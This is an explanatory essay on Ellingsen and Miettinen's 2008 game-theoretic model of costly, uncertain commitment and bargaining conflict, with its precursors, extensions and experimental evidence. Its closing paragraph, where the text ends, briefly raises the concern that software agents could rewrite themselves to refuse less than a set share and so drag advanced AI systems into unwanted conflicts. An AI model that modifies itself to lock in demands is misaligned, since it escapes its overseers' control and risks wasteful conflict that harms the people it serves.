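# Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2008 model of commitment and conflict in bargaining

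## Why informed bargainers might fail to agree

In *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2008, the economists Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen use game theory to model two parties who must divide a gain. Before talks begin, each party can try to bind itself to a minimum share. Ellingsen and Miettinen proved that if such an attempt has a small cost and sometimes fails, two rational and fully informed bargainers will both try to bind themselves to taking the whole gain. If both attempts succeed, neither party gets anything.

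The 2008 paper appears to have grown out of Ellingsen and Miettinen's July 2007 working paper, *Disagreement and Authority*. The working paper's abstract states that when commitments are irrevocable and slightly costly, either one party takes everything or both behave alike and probably fail to agree. Ellingsen and Miettinen concluded that organisations can avoid costly conflict only through a strongly unequal authority relationship. The 2008 paper adds the possibility that attempts to commit fail, which eliminates the outcomes in which one party takes everything.

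Both results go against the long-standing expectation that informed bargainers will reach an efficient outcome, meaning one where neither side could be made better off without making the other worse off. In a survey chapter for *Bargaining*, edited by Karagözoğlu and Hyndman (2022), Miettinen recounts that economists long took this efficiency for granted, though they thought theory could not determine which division the parties would choose. Yet strikes, lockouts and wars happen. Call the gain the pie and set its size to 1. Conflict means that both sides are bound to demands that add up to more than 1, so neither gets any of the pie. For any such outcome there is a division that both sides would prefer, and they can both see it if they know the size of the pie and each other's wishes.

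The standard economic explanation is private information. Suppose a seller would accept $90,000 for a house and a buyer would pay $100,000, but neither knows the other's limit. The seller, hoping for a keener buyer, holds out for $110,000, and a sale that would have helped both falls through. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that better haggling cannot eliminate this problem. VoxEU's *The losses from failed negotiations* explains their result: some trades must fail whenever the two sides' possible valuations overlap, so that there may be no gain from trade. In 1982, Ariel Rubinstein had shown that when two fully informed parties take turns making offers and lose by delay, bargaining has one rational outcome, which is efficient. Much applied work combined the two findings and treated private information as the main source of failed bargains, if not the only one.

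### Nash's demand game and free commitments

John Nash's 1953 demand game shows the limits of full information in bargaining. Two players, say Anna and Ben, each name a share of a pie of size 1 at the same time. If the shares add up to 1 or less, each player receives the share they named. Otherwise, both receive nothing.

Suppose Anna is committed to demanding 0.6 of the pie. Ben gets whatever he asks for up to 0.4 and nothing if he asks for more, so his best reply is 0.4. Anna's best reply to 0.4 is 0.6. These demands therefore form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own demand. Every pair of demands that exactly uses up the pie is an equilibrium. So is the pair in which both demand everything, since a player who faces a demand for the whole pie gets nothing whatever they ask for. Nash added some uncertainty to the game and used it to argue for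 one efficient division. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, contrast this use of the game with the view that simultaneous demands tend to be incompatible.

Suppose ordinary bargaining replaces the final demands and gives each side one half, the default division, when neither is bound. Before the talks, each side may bind itself to refuse anything less than some share, at no cost and with certain success. If Anna binds herself to one half, Ben gets one half by doing the same or by staying flexible, which means making no commitment attempt. If he binds himself to more, he gets nothing. Both binding themselves to one half is therefore an equilibrium, and it wastes nothing.

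The same reasoning applies to many other games. *Commitment games* (Renou, 2009) and *Bilateral commitment* (Bade, Haeringer and Renou, 2009) study players who can rule out some of their own actions before a game starts. If they can do so freely and irrevocably, every equilibrium in which nobody randomises in the original game is still an equilibrium outcome when this commitment stage is added. *Commitment games revisited* (Ishii, 2022) illustrates this with a small game. The first number in each cell is the first player's payoff.

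| | Second player chooses a | Second player chooses b |
|---|---|---|
| First player chooses a | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| First player chooses b | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the second player does, the first player earns more from b than from a (3 instead of 2, or 1 instead of 0), which means that b strictly dominates a. A second player who works this out can delete a from the first player's options, and then prefers b as well, since 1 is better than 0. Repeating such deletions until no dominated options remain is called iterated strict dominance, and here it leaves only the outcome in which both choose b. This method requires weaker assumptions than equilibrium does, because the players must be rational and expect each other to be rational, but need not guess each other's plans correctly.

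If both players in Ishii's game bind themselves to b in advance, neither gains by doing otherwise, so the old equilibrium survives. There is also a new equilibrium, in which the first player gives up b, the second then does best to choose a, and both earn 2 instead of 1. Commitment helps here, but in the class of two-player games that Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2006) analysed in an earlier version of *Bilateral Commitment*, the outcomes it can sustain are typically inefficient. So the theorem guarantees that an efficient equilibrium will survive if there was one before, but not that the players will reach it.

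The equilibrium in which Anna and Ben both commit to one half is also fragile. Anna's commitment never earns her more than staying flexible would, and it can earn her less. If Ben unexpectedly commits to 0.6, a flexible Anna can still accept 0.4, while a committed Anna gets nothing. Her commitment is therefore weakly dominated, but it can still be part of an equilibrium because she loses by it only if she has misjudged Ben. This changes if committing reduces a player's payoff even slightly. Dutta and Ishii (2013), in *Coordinating by Not Committing*, point out that a player whose opponent has committed to a single action is then strictly better off not committing, so equilibria in which both sides commit in this way disappear. In the games they studied, the players broadly want the same outcome and the small loss from committing steers them towards the best one, whereas two people dividing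 a pie want opposite things.

### Schelling on the strength of tied hands

The idea that bargainers might want to bind themselves comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) starts from a difficulty that arises under full information. At any price within the range both sides would accept, at least one side would concede a little more rather than lose the deal, and the other side knows it, so logic alone does not determine a price. Schelling looked for the answer in tactics, above all in deliberately giving up one's own freedom to concede.

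In one of Schelling's examples, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. Merely saying so would not convince the seller, so the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if the price exceeds $16,000. At $17,000, the buyer would gain $3,000 on the house but lose $5,000 on the bet, and so would rather walk away. The seller must then accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling saw that the seller could find the third party and pay to cancel the bet, so the commitment is weaker when the third party is easier to reach.

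In a less artificial example, trade union officials want $2 and expect management to offer $1.60. Before the talks, they persuade their members that management can afford $2, and perhaps that negotiators who accept much less are incompetent. The officials then can't settle for $1.60 without losing their posts or their hold on the membership. This gives management a reason to pay, because it faces a strike that the union leaders have made themselves unable to call off.

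A binding commitment works only if the other side learns of it in time. Schelling imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely. The first party to make a binding offer wins, because the other can only take it or leave it. He then supposed that the two parties bargain by letter, and that each commitment binds when signed but becomes known only when the letter arrives. Each party may sign before hearing from the other, and if both do, their commitments are incompatible and there is no sale. A party known to be unreachable by post has an advantage, because news of a rival commitment cannot deter it from making its own.

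Schelling's evidence was anecdotal, and he granted that an observer can seldom tell whether a negotiator who can no longer concede planned to be in that position. He showed that two letter writers might make incompatible demands, but he did not show that rational people would run that risk. If both know that the post is slow, they can see the danger, and either could ask for a modest share or wait.

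### Crawford's uncertain commitments

Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) was the first to model the idea formally, building on another of Schelling's remarks, that the parties are often unsure how strong a commitment is. Both sides begin by announcing demands at the same time. If the demands are compatible, the bargaining ends. Otherwise, each side privately learns its revoking cost, which is what it would lose by backing down, such as a leader's loss of face or votes. Both then decide, again at the same time, whether to stick to their demands or back down. If only one sticks, it gets its demand and the other gets the remainder, less its own revoking cost. If both stick, both get nothing.

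Everything turns on the fact that the costs are unknown when the demands go out. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, restates the model in a form that makes the arithmetic easy. The revoking cost is either zero or larger than the whole pie, and the large cost occurs with probability q, independently for each side. A bargainer who draws the large cost will always stick, because backing down would cost more than there is to win. If both back down, each accepts the other's offer and they share what is left over. (In Crawford's original they get a fixed compromise instead.)

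Suppose that q = 0.2 and that Anna and Ben are each expected to demand one half. If Anna demanded 0.6 instead, the demands would add up to 1.1, and four things could happen.

| Anna's revoking cost | Ben's revoking cost | Probability | Result | Anna's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Zero | 0.16 | Ben backs down | 0.60 |
| Zero | Large | 0.16 | Anna backs down | 0.50 |
| Zero | Zero | 0.64 | Both back down | 0.55 |
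| Large | Large | 0.04 | Conflict | 0 |

A side with no revoking cost prefers to back down here. Ben expects 0.44 if he backs down and at most 0.40 if he sticks to his demand. For Anna, the figures are 0.54 and 0.48. Her bolder demand gives her an average share of 0.528, more than the half she would get by asking for half, so the even split is not an equilibrium. An uneven split is not one either, because the side with the smaller share can gain in the same way by demanding more.

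This leads to Crawford's result that conflict must be possible in every equilibrium if large revoking costs are unlikely enough, which in Dutta's version means a q below one half. A bold demand is less risky when commitments seldom hold. At q = 0.2, Anna's bold demand leads to conflict only one time in twenty-five, and she can retreat at no cost if she turns out not to be bound. At q = 0.6, both sides would be stuck 36% of the time and the same demand would bring her only 0.352 on average, so she would do better to ask for half. Agreement can then be an equilibrium, but so can conflict, as Dutta shows for his own version and as Gori and Villanacci showed in 2011 for Crawford's.

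Crawford's model fills much of the gap Schelling left, but when commitments are likely to hold, it allows both peace and conflict and gives no basis for predicting which will occur. Its bargainers also are not fully informed. When deciding whether to keep a commitment, each side knows only its own cost of revoking it, so an economist who attributes every failed bargain to private information could explain these failures the same way. Ellingsen and Miettinen removed this private information. In their model, both sides know the probability that an attempted commitment will bind, that probability does not depend on how much a side demands, and each attempt has a small cost.

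## The case that commitment makes conflict unavoidable

In Ellingsen and Miettinen's game, Anna and Ben each make one choice, at the same time, before they start bargaining. They can stay flexible or attempt to commit to a share of the pie, up to the whole of it. An attempt costs c and succeeds with probability q, regardless of the share and of whether the other side's attempt succeeds. A bargainer whose attempt fails remains flexible but has still paid c. A successful commitment is permanent, and neither side can make a new one once bargaining begins.

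Failed attempts at commitment are fairly common in politics. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* gives the example of the Greek debt talks of 2015. In May the prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, publicly ruled out backing down on pensions and labour issues. In July he signed a preliminary agreement that included pension cuts and labour market liberalisation, in return for an €86 billion rescue package. An attempt can also fail because the facts change. In *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, Miettinen and Vanberg (2024) imagine a country that takes a public position in climate talks on the grounds that each country's effort should match its emissions per head. If new evidence then shows that its own emissions are higher than expected, its negotiators have an excuse to give way.

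Each side's payoff depends on who is bound by a commitment when the talks start. *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information* (Miettinen, 2022) sets out the rules, summarized below.

| Who is bound | What happens |
|---|---|
| Neither side | Each gets its default share, y |
| One side only | That side gets the share it is bound to, and the other accepts the rest |
| Both, to demands that add up to 1 or less | They agree, and each gets at least its demand |
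| Both, to demands that add up to more than 1 | Conflict: both get nothing |

Ellingsen and Miettinen take the default division as given. Tatur points out that this is not a problem for studying wasted gains, but it makes the model of little use for predicting how bargainers who do agree will divide the pie.

### Deleting the strategies

The result comes from iterated strict dominance. The numerical example here is a reconstruction from the assumptions above, with a success probability of 0.9, a commitment cost of 0.01 and an equal default division.

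Suppose Anna tries to commit to demanding one half or less. If she succeeds and Ben is not bound, she gets no more than the half she would have had anyway. If she succeeds and Ben is bound, she gets no more than what he leaves her, which she could have had by staying flexible. If she fails, she gets the same share as if she had not tried. In every case she has spent 0.01 and gained nothing, so flexibility strictly dominates all such attempts.

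The same is true for Ben, so Anna can assume that he will either stay flexible or attempt more than one half. Any two demands above one half add up to more than 1, so a demand of 0.6 conflicts with anything Ben might still demand, just as a demand for everything does. Asking for 0.6 instead of everything only reduces what Anna gets when she is bound and Ben is not. If Ben stays flexible, an attempt at 0.6 earns her 0.58 on average and an attempt at everything earns her 0.94. If Ben attempts 0.6, the figures are 0.085 and 0.121. Every other demand between one half and the whole pie is worse than demanding everything for the same reason.

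Each side now has two strategies left, with these average payoffs (Anna's first).

| | Ben stays flexible | Ben demands everything |
|---|---|---|
| Anna stays flexible | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.05, 0.94 |
| Anna demands everything | 0.94, 0.05 | 0.085, 0.085 |

If only Anna attempts commitment, she gets the whole pie nine times in ten and half of it otherwise, for an average of 0.95 before the cost of the attempt. Ben gets half the pie when her attempt fails, for an average of 0.05. If both attempt to commit to demanding everything, both are bound 81% of the time and the pie is lost. Each is the only one bound 9% of the time and then takes the whole pie. In the remaining 1%, neither is bound and they split it. Each therefore averages 0.095, or 0.085 after the cost.

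Anna does better by demanding everything whatever Ben does. She gets 0.94 instead of 0.5 if he stays flexible, and 0.085 instead of 0.05 if he demands everything. The same is true for Ben. This rules out flexibility too, so the only outcome left is the one in which both demand everything. Each then gets about a sixth of what they would have had if neither had tried to commit. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to stay flexible would not help unless the promise were binding, since each would gain 0.44 by breaking it if the other kept it.

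The general condition is easy to see once Ben is expected to demand everything. If he is bound, Anna gets nothing whether she has tried to commit or not. If her own attempt fails, it makes no difference either. It matters only when hers succeeds and his fails, which happens with probability q(1−q), and it then brings her the whole pie instead of her default share, a gain of 1−y. She should therefore make the attempt if

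q(1−q)(1−y) > c.

In the example, the left side is 0.045 and the right side is 0.01. Against a flexible Ben, the attempt is worth even more, q(1−y), so this condition alone is enough to eliminate flexibility. Conflict then occurs with probability q².

The order of the deletions matters because flexibility is a good strategy against moderate demands. If Ben attempted 0.8, Anna would average 0.23 by staying flexible but only 0.103 by demanding everything, because she would often destroy the 0.2 he was leaving her. Conceding becomes worthless only after both sides have concluded that the other will never make a moderate demand.

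### What the small cost does

Without the cost of committing, which is only one hundredth of the pie, the peaceful equilibrium in which both sides commit to demanding half would survive, even though attempts to commit fail one time in ten. If Anna demanded everything instead, she would get only 0.14 of the pie on average, because Ben's commitment would usually hold and their demands would conflict. Each side's commitment deters the other from demanding more, much as in Crawford's model when commitments are likely to hold.

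With a cost of 0.01, each side can save 0.01 by dropping its attempt and relying on the other's moderation. But once Ben has dropped his, Anna's best reply is to demand everything instead of one half. Each side has to bear the cost of its own part of the deterrent, so the deterrent fails however small that cost is. Miettinen and Vanberg sum up the 2008 result as showing that a small cost can make impasse considerably more likely and the waste more severe.

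Ellingsen and Miettinen also treat the case where c is exactly zero. Attempts at one half or less are then only weakly dominated. If the players discard weakly dominated strategies as well, analogous results follow, and for any q strictly between 0 and 1 both sides again demand everything. A rational player has less reason to discard these strategies than strictly dominated ones, because she loses nothing by making a weakly dominated commitment if she has judged the other side correctly.

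### Certain and uncertain commitment

In one respect, the danger of conflict is smaller when commitments always hold than when they can fail, because two outcomes without conflict remain possible. With q = 1 and the other numbers unchanged, the game between the two remaining strategies looks like this.

| | Ben stays flexible | Ben demands everything |
|---|---|---|
| Anna stays flexible | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.99 |
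| Anna demands everything | 0.99, 0 | −0.01, −0.01 |

This table requires a slightly different argument. When Ben's commitment is sure to hold, Anna does equally badly against it whether she attempts 0.8 or everything, so neither attempt strictly dominates the other. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, restates the step needed here, which is that a player can do better than any such demand by randomising. Anna could instead demand everything with probability 0.8 and stay flexible with probability 0.2. Against a flexible Ben, this earns her 0.892 on average, compared with 0.79 from attempting 0.8. Against a committed Ben, she incurs the commitment cost only four times in five, and when she is flexible she also collects whatever he leaves.

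This time, staying flexible can be the better choice. A player who expects the other to demand everything loses 0.01 by doing the same and gets zero by staying flexible. So in one equilibrium Anna takes the whole pie and Ben lets her, and in another the roles are reversed. In a third, both randomise. If Ben stays flexible with probability 0.02, Anna earns 0.01 on average from either strategy, so she is willing to randomise. When both randomise this way, each tries to take everything with probability 0.98, and they collide about 96% of the time. Each earns 0.01 on average, a fiftieth of their share in an even split. Lowering the cost c makes this worse, because each player stays flexible with probability 2c.

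Ellingsen and Miettinen report these three outcomes for commitments that never fail. Deletion alone does not quite lead to them, because it leaves each player with two strategies, which makes four possible combinations. To reach one of the lopsided outcomes, Anna and Ben must also have matching expectations about which of them will give way.

Now suppose commitments fail 3% of the time, and everyone expects Anna to demand everything and Ben to yield. If Ben yields, he gets half the pie when her attempt fails, which is worth 0.015 on average. If he demands everything too, he usually ends up in a conflict, but he loses nothing by it because Anna would have left him nothing anyway. When her attempt fails and his succeeds, he gets the whole pie. His average payoff is just under 0.02 after the cost, so he is better off demanding everything. Miettinen and Perea (2010), in *Commitment in Alternating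 Offers Bargaining*, give the same explanation: the other side's extreme demand leaves so little that even a small chance of it failing makes it worth trying to be the only one whose commitment succeeds.

This casts doubt on the 2007 working paper's conclusion that a strongly unequal authority relationship is the way to avoid costly conflict. If authority means only that both sides expect the subordinate to give way, it prevents conflict when the superior's commitments never fail. But if commitments succeed with probability 0.9, the subordinate gets 0.05 by deferring and 0.085 by resisting. To prevent conflict in that case, authority would have to mean something stronger, such as taking away the subordinate's ability to commit at all.

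### How large the danger zone is

The condition q(1−q)(1−y) > c fails when success is too unlikely or too likely, and a higher cost narrows the range of probabilities that satisfy it. The limits below assume an even default division.

| Commitment cost | Success probabilities for which both must demand everything | Chance of conflict at the top of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.002 to 0.998 | 99.6% |
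| 0.01 | 0.02 to 0.98 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 0.11 to 0.89 | 79% |
| 0.1 | 0.28 to 0.72 | 52% |

If an attempt costs more than an eighth of the pie, no success probability satisfies the condition. At lower costs, the condition can fail because success is either too unlikely or too likely. When the cost is 0.01 and attempts succeed less than 2% of the time, they are not worth making even against a flexible opponent, so the two sides split the pie. When attempts succeed 99% of the time, the opponent's attempt is too unlikely to fail for a counter-attempt to be worth its cost, and the lopsided outcomes return along with the randomised one.

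Attempts to commit are therefore unavoidable, but how often they lead to conflict varies a great deal. When each attempt has a 0.1 probability of success, both sides still demand everything, but they conflict only 1% of the time and each receives 0.485 on average. At a probability of 0.5, they conflict 25% of the time and average 0.365. In the model, impasse is almost certain only when commitments are almost sure to hold and cost next to nothing. Miettinen considers such nearly perfect commitment power just as unlikely as perfect commitment power, so the middle of the range is probably a better guide to real negotiations than the extremes.

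An uneven default division does not protect the stronger side. Suppose Anna would get 0.8 in ordinary bargaining and Ben 0.2. If each commitment attempt succeeds with probability 0.9 and has a cost of 0.01, the condition still holds for both. Both demand everything, and Anna's expected payoff is 0.088 while Ben's is 0.082. Anna loses nearly all of her advantage because the default division applies only when both attempts fail, which happens one time in a hundred.

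If Anna's default share is 0.9, her possible gain from a counter-attempt (0.009) no longer covers the cost, while Ben, with a default share of 0.1, still gains by demanding everything. Anna anticipates this and stays flexible. There is no conflict, and on average she gets 0.09 while Ben gets 0.90. As Miettinen recounts, the economist Frederik Zeuthen argued in 1930 that the party with less to lose from conflict and more to win from standing firm will be readier to insist. In this example that party is Ben, who has the poor default position.

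### How much the bargainers need to know

The result does not require private information. When the two sides choose, neither knows whether a commitment will hold, and neither knows more about this than the other. In the model, conflict can therefore occur without one side being ignorant of something the other knows, so this kind of ignorance need not explain every strike or war.

Miettinen adds that the 2008 result benefits from the weaker assumptions behind iterated strict dominance, which is applied here in three steps. Anna can rule out attempts to commit to one half or less just by looking after her own interests. She can rule out moderate demands only if she also believes that Ben looks after his. She can rule out flexibility only if she believes that Ben has ruled out moderate demands himself, which he will have done if he believes that she is rational. Only one outcome remains, so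 the result is stronger than Crawford's and leaves no better equilibrium for sensible people to settle on.

The argument depends heavily on the last of these beliefs, though. In the example with q = 0.9, Anna gains only 0.035 by demanding everything if Ben does the same, but she loses 0.127 if he demands 0.8. If she expects him to demand either 0.8 or everything, she does better to stay flexible when she thinks the chance of 0.8 is more than about 22%.

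## The case that agreement can survive

Anna does better to concede if Ben's demand is probably moderate, but in the 2008 model they choose at the same time, so she has to guess what he will demand. Some economists have worked out what happens when she can see his demand first. Others have dropped the assumption that every demand is equally likely to bind, or that a commitment lasts forever. Each change can restore agreement, but only under certain conditions and often on unequal terms.

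### Seeing the other side's demand

Li (2011), in *Commitment and compromise in bargaining*, has both sides announce their demands before either decides whether to attempt commitment. This makes compromise an equilibrium, although conflict remains one too. Chung and Wood (2019), in *Threats and promises in bargaining*, have the sides attempt commitment one after the other, and find that the first can dissuade the second from responding with a threat by keeping its own threat moderate.

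In the example from the 2008 model, attempts to commit succeed with probability 0.9 and cost 0.01 of the pie, and the default division is even. Anna now goes first, and Ben sees her demand but not whether her attempt will succeed. If he responds by demanding everything, he gains half the pie in the 9% of cases where his attempt succeeds and hers fails, which is worth 0.035 on average after the cost. But in 81% of cases both are bound, and he loses the share she was leaving him. He therefore stays flexible if she leaves him at least about 0.043 of the pie, since 0.81 times that share is about 0.035.

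Anna does best to demand the remaining 0.957. She averages 0.90 and Ben 0.09, and the only waste is the 0.01 she spends on her attempt. If she demanded 0.97 instead, Ben would make an attempt of his own, and her average would drop to about 0.08. When attempts are less reliable, she has to leave him much more.

| Success probability | Share Anna leaves Ben | Anna's average | Ben's average | Each side's average if they choose at the same time |
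|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.460 | 0.510 | 0.480 | 0.365 |
| 0.7 | 0.194 | 0.704 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| 0.9 | 0.043 | 0.901 | 0.089 | 0.085 |

At a success probability of 0.5, the result is close to an even split. At 0.9, conflict disappears, but nearly all the gain from avoiding it goes to Anna, and Ben is hardly better off. Going first is then worth ten times as much as going second. If both sides rush to be first and choose simultaneously, they are playing the 2008 game again.

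Chung and Wood add that a threat may not be enough. Anna could threaten to refuse anything below 0.957 and still ask for more once Ben has chosen to stay flexible. If she would be tempted to do so, she must also promise to accept 0.957. The payoff rules used here already include that promise, because when only one side is bound, it gets exactly the share it is bound to.

Ben does not need to know whether Anna's attempt has succeeded, but he needs to know exactly how much she is demanding. In his chapter for Karagözoğlu and Hyndman's volume, Miettinen replies to Li and to Chung and Wood on this point. Suppose Ben's information is noisy, so any demand could look like any other. If he is certain that Anna will demand 0.957, he will attribute any other reading to error and stay flexible whatever he sees. Anna can then demand everything and average 0.94 instead of 0.90. Ben can work this out too,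 so he can't keep expecting 0.957, and both sides end up demanding everything. Miettinen takes this from a general theorem that Kyle Bagwell published in 1995.

The argument looks stronger than it is because it holds even if the noise is very slight. It depends on Ben being completely sure of Anna's demand before he looks. If he thought she might be choosing at random between a moderate demand and a greedy one, he would learn something from an accurate reading, and she would again have a reason to be moderate. The reply is more convincing where demands are hard to read, for example when a government's public position is vague about what it would accept.

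### Choosing whether to back down

Ellingsen and Miettinen assume that a commitment attempt is equally likely to succeed whatever share the bargainer demands. In his 2011 paper, Dutta derives the chance of success from the bargainers' own choices. His model has the same stages as Crawford's, except that each side learns both sides' revoking costs before deciding whether to stick to its demand.

Suppose Anna is certain to stick to her demand, and Ben's cost of revoking his commitment is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.25. Ben gets nothing if he sticks too, so he backs down only if Anna's offer is worth more to him than the cost of revoking. The more she demands, the more likely he is to stick. If she demands 0.6, she offers him 0.4, and he sticks 68% of the time. If she demands 0.9, she offers him 0.1, and he sticks 92% of the time. If she demands everything, he never has a reason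 to back down.

Sometimes both costs are low enough that either side would yield if it expected the other to stick. There are then two possible outcomes. To determine which one occurs, Dutta assumes that each side observes the costs with a tiny error. Using a technique from the theory of global games, he shows that the bargainers then settle on the outcome that is less risky given their doubts about each other. When both face the same cost, the side with the clearly larger demand backs down, unless the cost is so high that both stick. Each side therefore wants to ask for a little less than the other, and no incompatible pair of demands is stable.

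In this version, conflict never occurs in equilibrium if both sides face the same uncertain cost. If their costs are independent, conflict disappears when high costs are likely enough, and an even split is then an equilibrium. When low costs are more likely, conflict remains possible, but demanding the whole pie is never part of an equilibrium.

The result depends on the tiny error in observing costs as well as on the range of possible costs. Dutta gives an example in which costs vary continuously and are the same for both sides, but conflict is possible again because both sides observe them perfectly. When revoking costs are all-or-nothing, conflict is always possible, because a more moderate demand can't get the other side to back down if it is stuck with its commitment.

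Whether agreement survives therefore depends largely on what makes a commitment hold. Dutta's main example is the activist Anna Hazare's campaign for an anti-corruption bill in India. The campaign and the government made incompatible demands before anyone knew which way public opinion would go. Rallies, polls and news reports soon showed that Hazare would lose credibility with a very large following if he gave way, while the government had much less to lose. The government backed down. Such losses vary in size, and a leader might well accept a small embarrassment in return for a good offer but not for a poor one.

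If a negotiator's instructions forbid certain terms, a better offer makes no difference if it is still below the limit. The size of the offer also doesn't matter when a commitment fails because of outside events. In Miettinen and Vanberg's climate example, the chance that new emissions figures will appear does not depend on how much the other countries demand. The fixed probability in the 2008 model suits these cases better than that of a politician worried about losing face.

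### Commitments that wear off

The 2008 model's most drastic assumption is probably that two sides with incompatible commitments lose the pie for good. In practice, strikes end, and most governments that break off talks eventually return to them. Schelling had already criticised Nash for assuming that bargainers could commit themselves never to negotiate again.

Ellingsen and Miettinen themselves dropped this assumption in *Tough Negotiations* (2014). In that model, bargaining can go on indefinitely, and each commitment may lapse at any time. A bargainer whose commitment has lapsed can accept the other's terms or make a new commitment. If each side's choices depend only on the current commitments, the only outcome is that both begin with incompatible demands, wait, and agree as soon as one commitment lapses.

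The loss now comes from waiting. A simplified calculation gives an idea of its size. It assumes identical bargainers who discount the future at 5% a year, and free commitments that always take hold at first and are equally likely to lapse at any moment. If commitments last one year on average, the first of the two lapses after six months on average, and the delay reduces the value of the pie by about 2.4%. The side still committed can get about 0.51 of the pie, because if it asked for more, the other would rather commit again than settle. If commitments last ten years on average, the expected wait is five years, the loss is 20%, and the side still committed gets 0.60.

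So the two sides always reach agreement in the end, and when commitments wear off quickly, the losses are small and the terms fairly equal. But both sides still start by making demands they know to be incompatible, and the waste can be serious if commitments are durable or if waiting is itself damaging, as in a war.

Repeated bargaining may help more. Pei studies two parties who divide a new pie in every period, with each agreed division becoming the default for the next. Giving in sets a precedent, so a bargainer has more reason to resist an unfair demand. If both parties are patient and commitment costs little, there are equilibria in which they commit to equal shares in almost every period. However, Pei assumes that commitments always hold, and he proves only that such equilibria exist, not that the parties will reach one. After an extreme division, there are also equilibria in which both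 parties nearly always demand everything.

Dutta (2024), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, lets the parties make new demands after each failed round, and the penalty for backing down grows with the size of the concession. Agreement is immediate between "familiar" bargainers, Dutta's term for parties who never settle on a wasteful plan when both would prefer another. Without that condition, the parties may take time to agree, softening their demands over time.

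The number of bargainers and the voting rule matter too. Miettinen and Vanberg (2025) find that when three or more parties negotiate, only a unanimity requirement leads to inefficient delay, and that letting a proposal pass with one party opposed is enough to restore full efficiency. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023) explain in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* that under any less-than-unanimity rule, the parties compete to be included in the winning coalition, and an aggressive commitment makes a party more likely to be left out. This competition doesn't arise in two-party bargaining, since both must agree.

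In *Economic Theory Bulletin*, Hang and Wen dispute that unanimity itself is the problem. In their model, the parties attempt commitment one after another, in random order, and each sees which earlier attempts succeeded. Agreement is then immediate even under unanimity, and the first party whose attempt succeeds in effect makes the proposal. As in Chung and Wood's model, the parties must accept an order and see accurately what the others have done.

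### Evidence from experiments and disputes

Few experiments bear directly on this. The most relevant is Chlaß and Miettinen's, which appeared as a working paper in 2025 and in the *Journal of Economic Behavior & Organization* in January 2026. They recruited 288 students in Jena, Germany, and had pairs of them divide 12 euros. Each student played 16 rounds, always as proposer or always as responder, with a new partner every time. If a pair failed to agree, the proposer received 2 euros and the responder nothing, which left 10 euros to gain from agreement.

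Each student played one of three versions of the game. In the ordinary ultimatum game, the proposer made a single offer and the responder chose the smallest amount they would accept, without either seeing the other's choice. In the second version, the responder could commit to a minimum, which the proposer saw before making an offer. In the third, both players could commit to a minimum at the same time, and both saw the commitments before the proposer made an offer.

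If the players cared only about money, a responder who could commit should have demanded 10 euros and left the proposer with 2. No responder did. Their commitments averaged about 6.4 euros, and the most common was an even split. Proposers in the ultimatum game asked for much more, although they were in almost the same strategic position as a responder who alone could commit. When both sides could commit, proposers had nothing to gain by committing, since they could wait and match their offer to the responder's demand. Most of them committed anyway, and in the later rounds almost everyone on both sides asked for 5 or 6 euros.

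Being able to commit also made agreement more likely. By the last round, the agreement rate was about 21 percentage points higher than in the ultimatum game when only responders could commit, and about 26 points higher when both could. Efficiency in the late rounds was close to 100% in both commitment games. But players had to learn this. When both could commit, the agreement rate rose by about two percentage points a round, so attempts to commit clashed more often in early rounds. Chlaß and Miettinen think the most likely explanations are reciprocity and a concern that both sides should have similar opportunities.

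These results are encouraging, but the experiment did not test the 2008 model's central mechanism. Commitments in the experiment cost nothing and always bound, and under those conditions theory also allows both sides to commit to one half. A test of the mechanism would need commitment attempts that cost a little and sometimes fail, and both sides would have to choose simultaneously. Miettinen mentions a 2010 doctoral dissertation by Giwa that reports results in line with the 2008 predictions, but he also wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet cleanly tested models of strategic commitment in the laboratory.

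The 12 euros also had an obvious fair division. In many disputes, each side can defend a different division as fair, such as equal shares or shares in proportion to what each contributed. Miettinen points out that delay is common in bargaining experiments with such competing ideas of fairness, and suggests that people commit to whichever idea suits them better.

Two other experiments test what happens when one side can see the other's commitment. In 2001, Fershtman and Gneezy let one party in an ultimatum game send a delegate. That party earned more, and when the other side could see the delegate's contract, proposers responded to it with acceptable offers. This fits the idea that a visible commitment can win a concession without causing conflict, although only one side could commit. A 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues, which Chlaß and Miettinen describe, is less favourable. Responders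 chose how much to demand and how costly it would be to back down. In some cases they first learned what the proposer had committed to, but this did not change how they committed. That is a problem for Chung and Wood's solution, which depends on the second side holding back when it sees a moderate demand.

Evidence from real disputes concerns how long they last, so it bears more on the 2014 model than on the 2008 one. If commitments are equally likely to lapse at any moment, a strike that has lasted two months should be as likely to end in the coming week as one that has just begun. Models based on private information generally predict either that conflict is short or that it becomes more likely to end as it goes on, because the two sides learn about each other. Miettinen reports that Kiefer (1988) found that American labour disputes were equally likely to end however long they had lasted.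 Kessler (1996) found that the chance of settling car injury claims did not rise over time, but Fenn and Rickman (1999) found that it did for health insurance claims in Britain.

None of these patterns identifies the cause of a dispute. If some strikes are easier to settle than others, the easy ones end first, which lowers the average chance of settlement among those that remain. The overall settlement rate could therefore stay constant even if each strike became more likely to settle as it went on, so a constant rate does not rule out private information.

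## What the model supports in the debate about AI agents

People who want to commit themselves to a bargaining position have to rely on bets, contracts and public promises, which usually leave some way out. A software agent might be able to rewrite itself so that it can't accept less than a certain share. Some AI safety researchers fear that this could lead advanced AI systems into conflicts that neither side wants.

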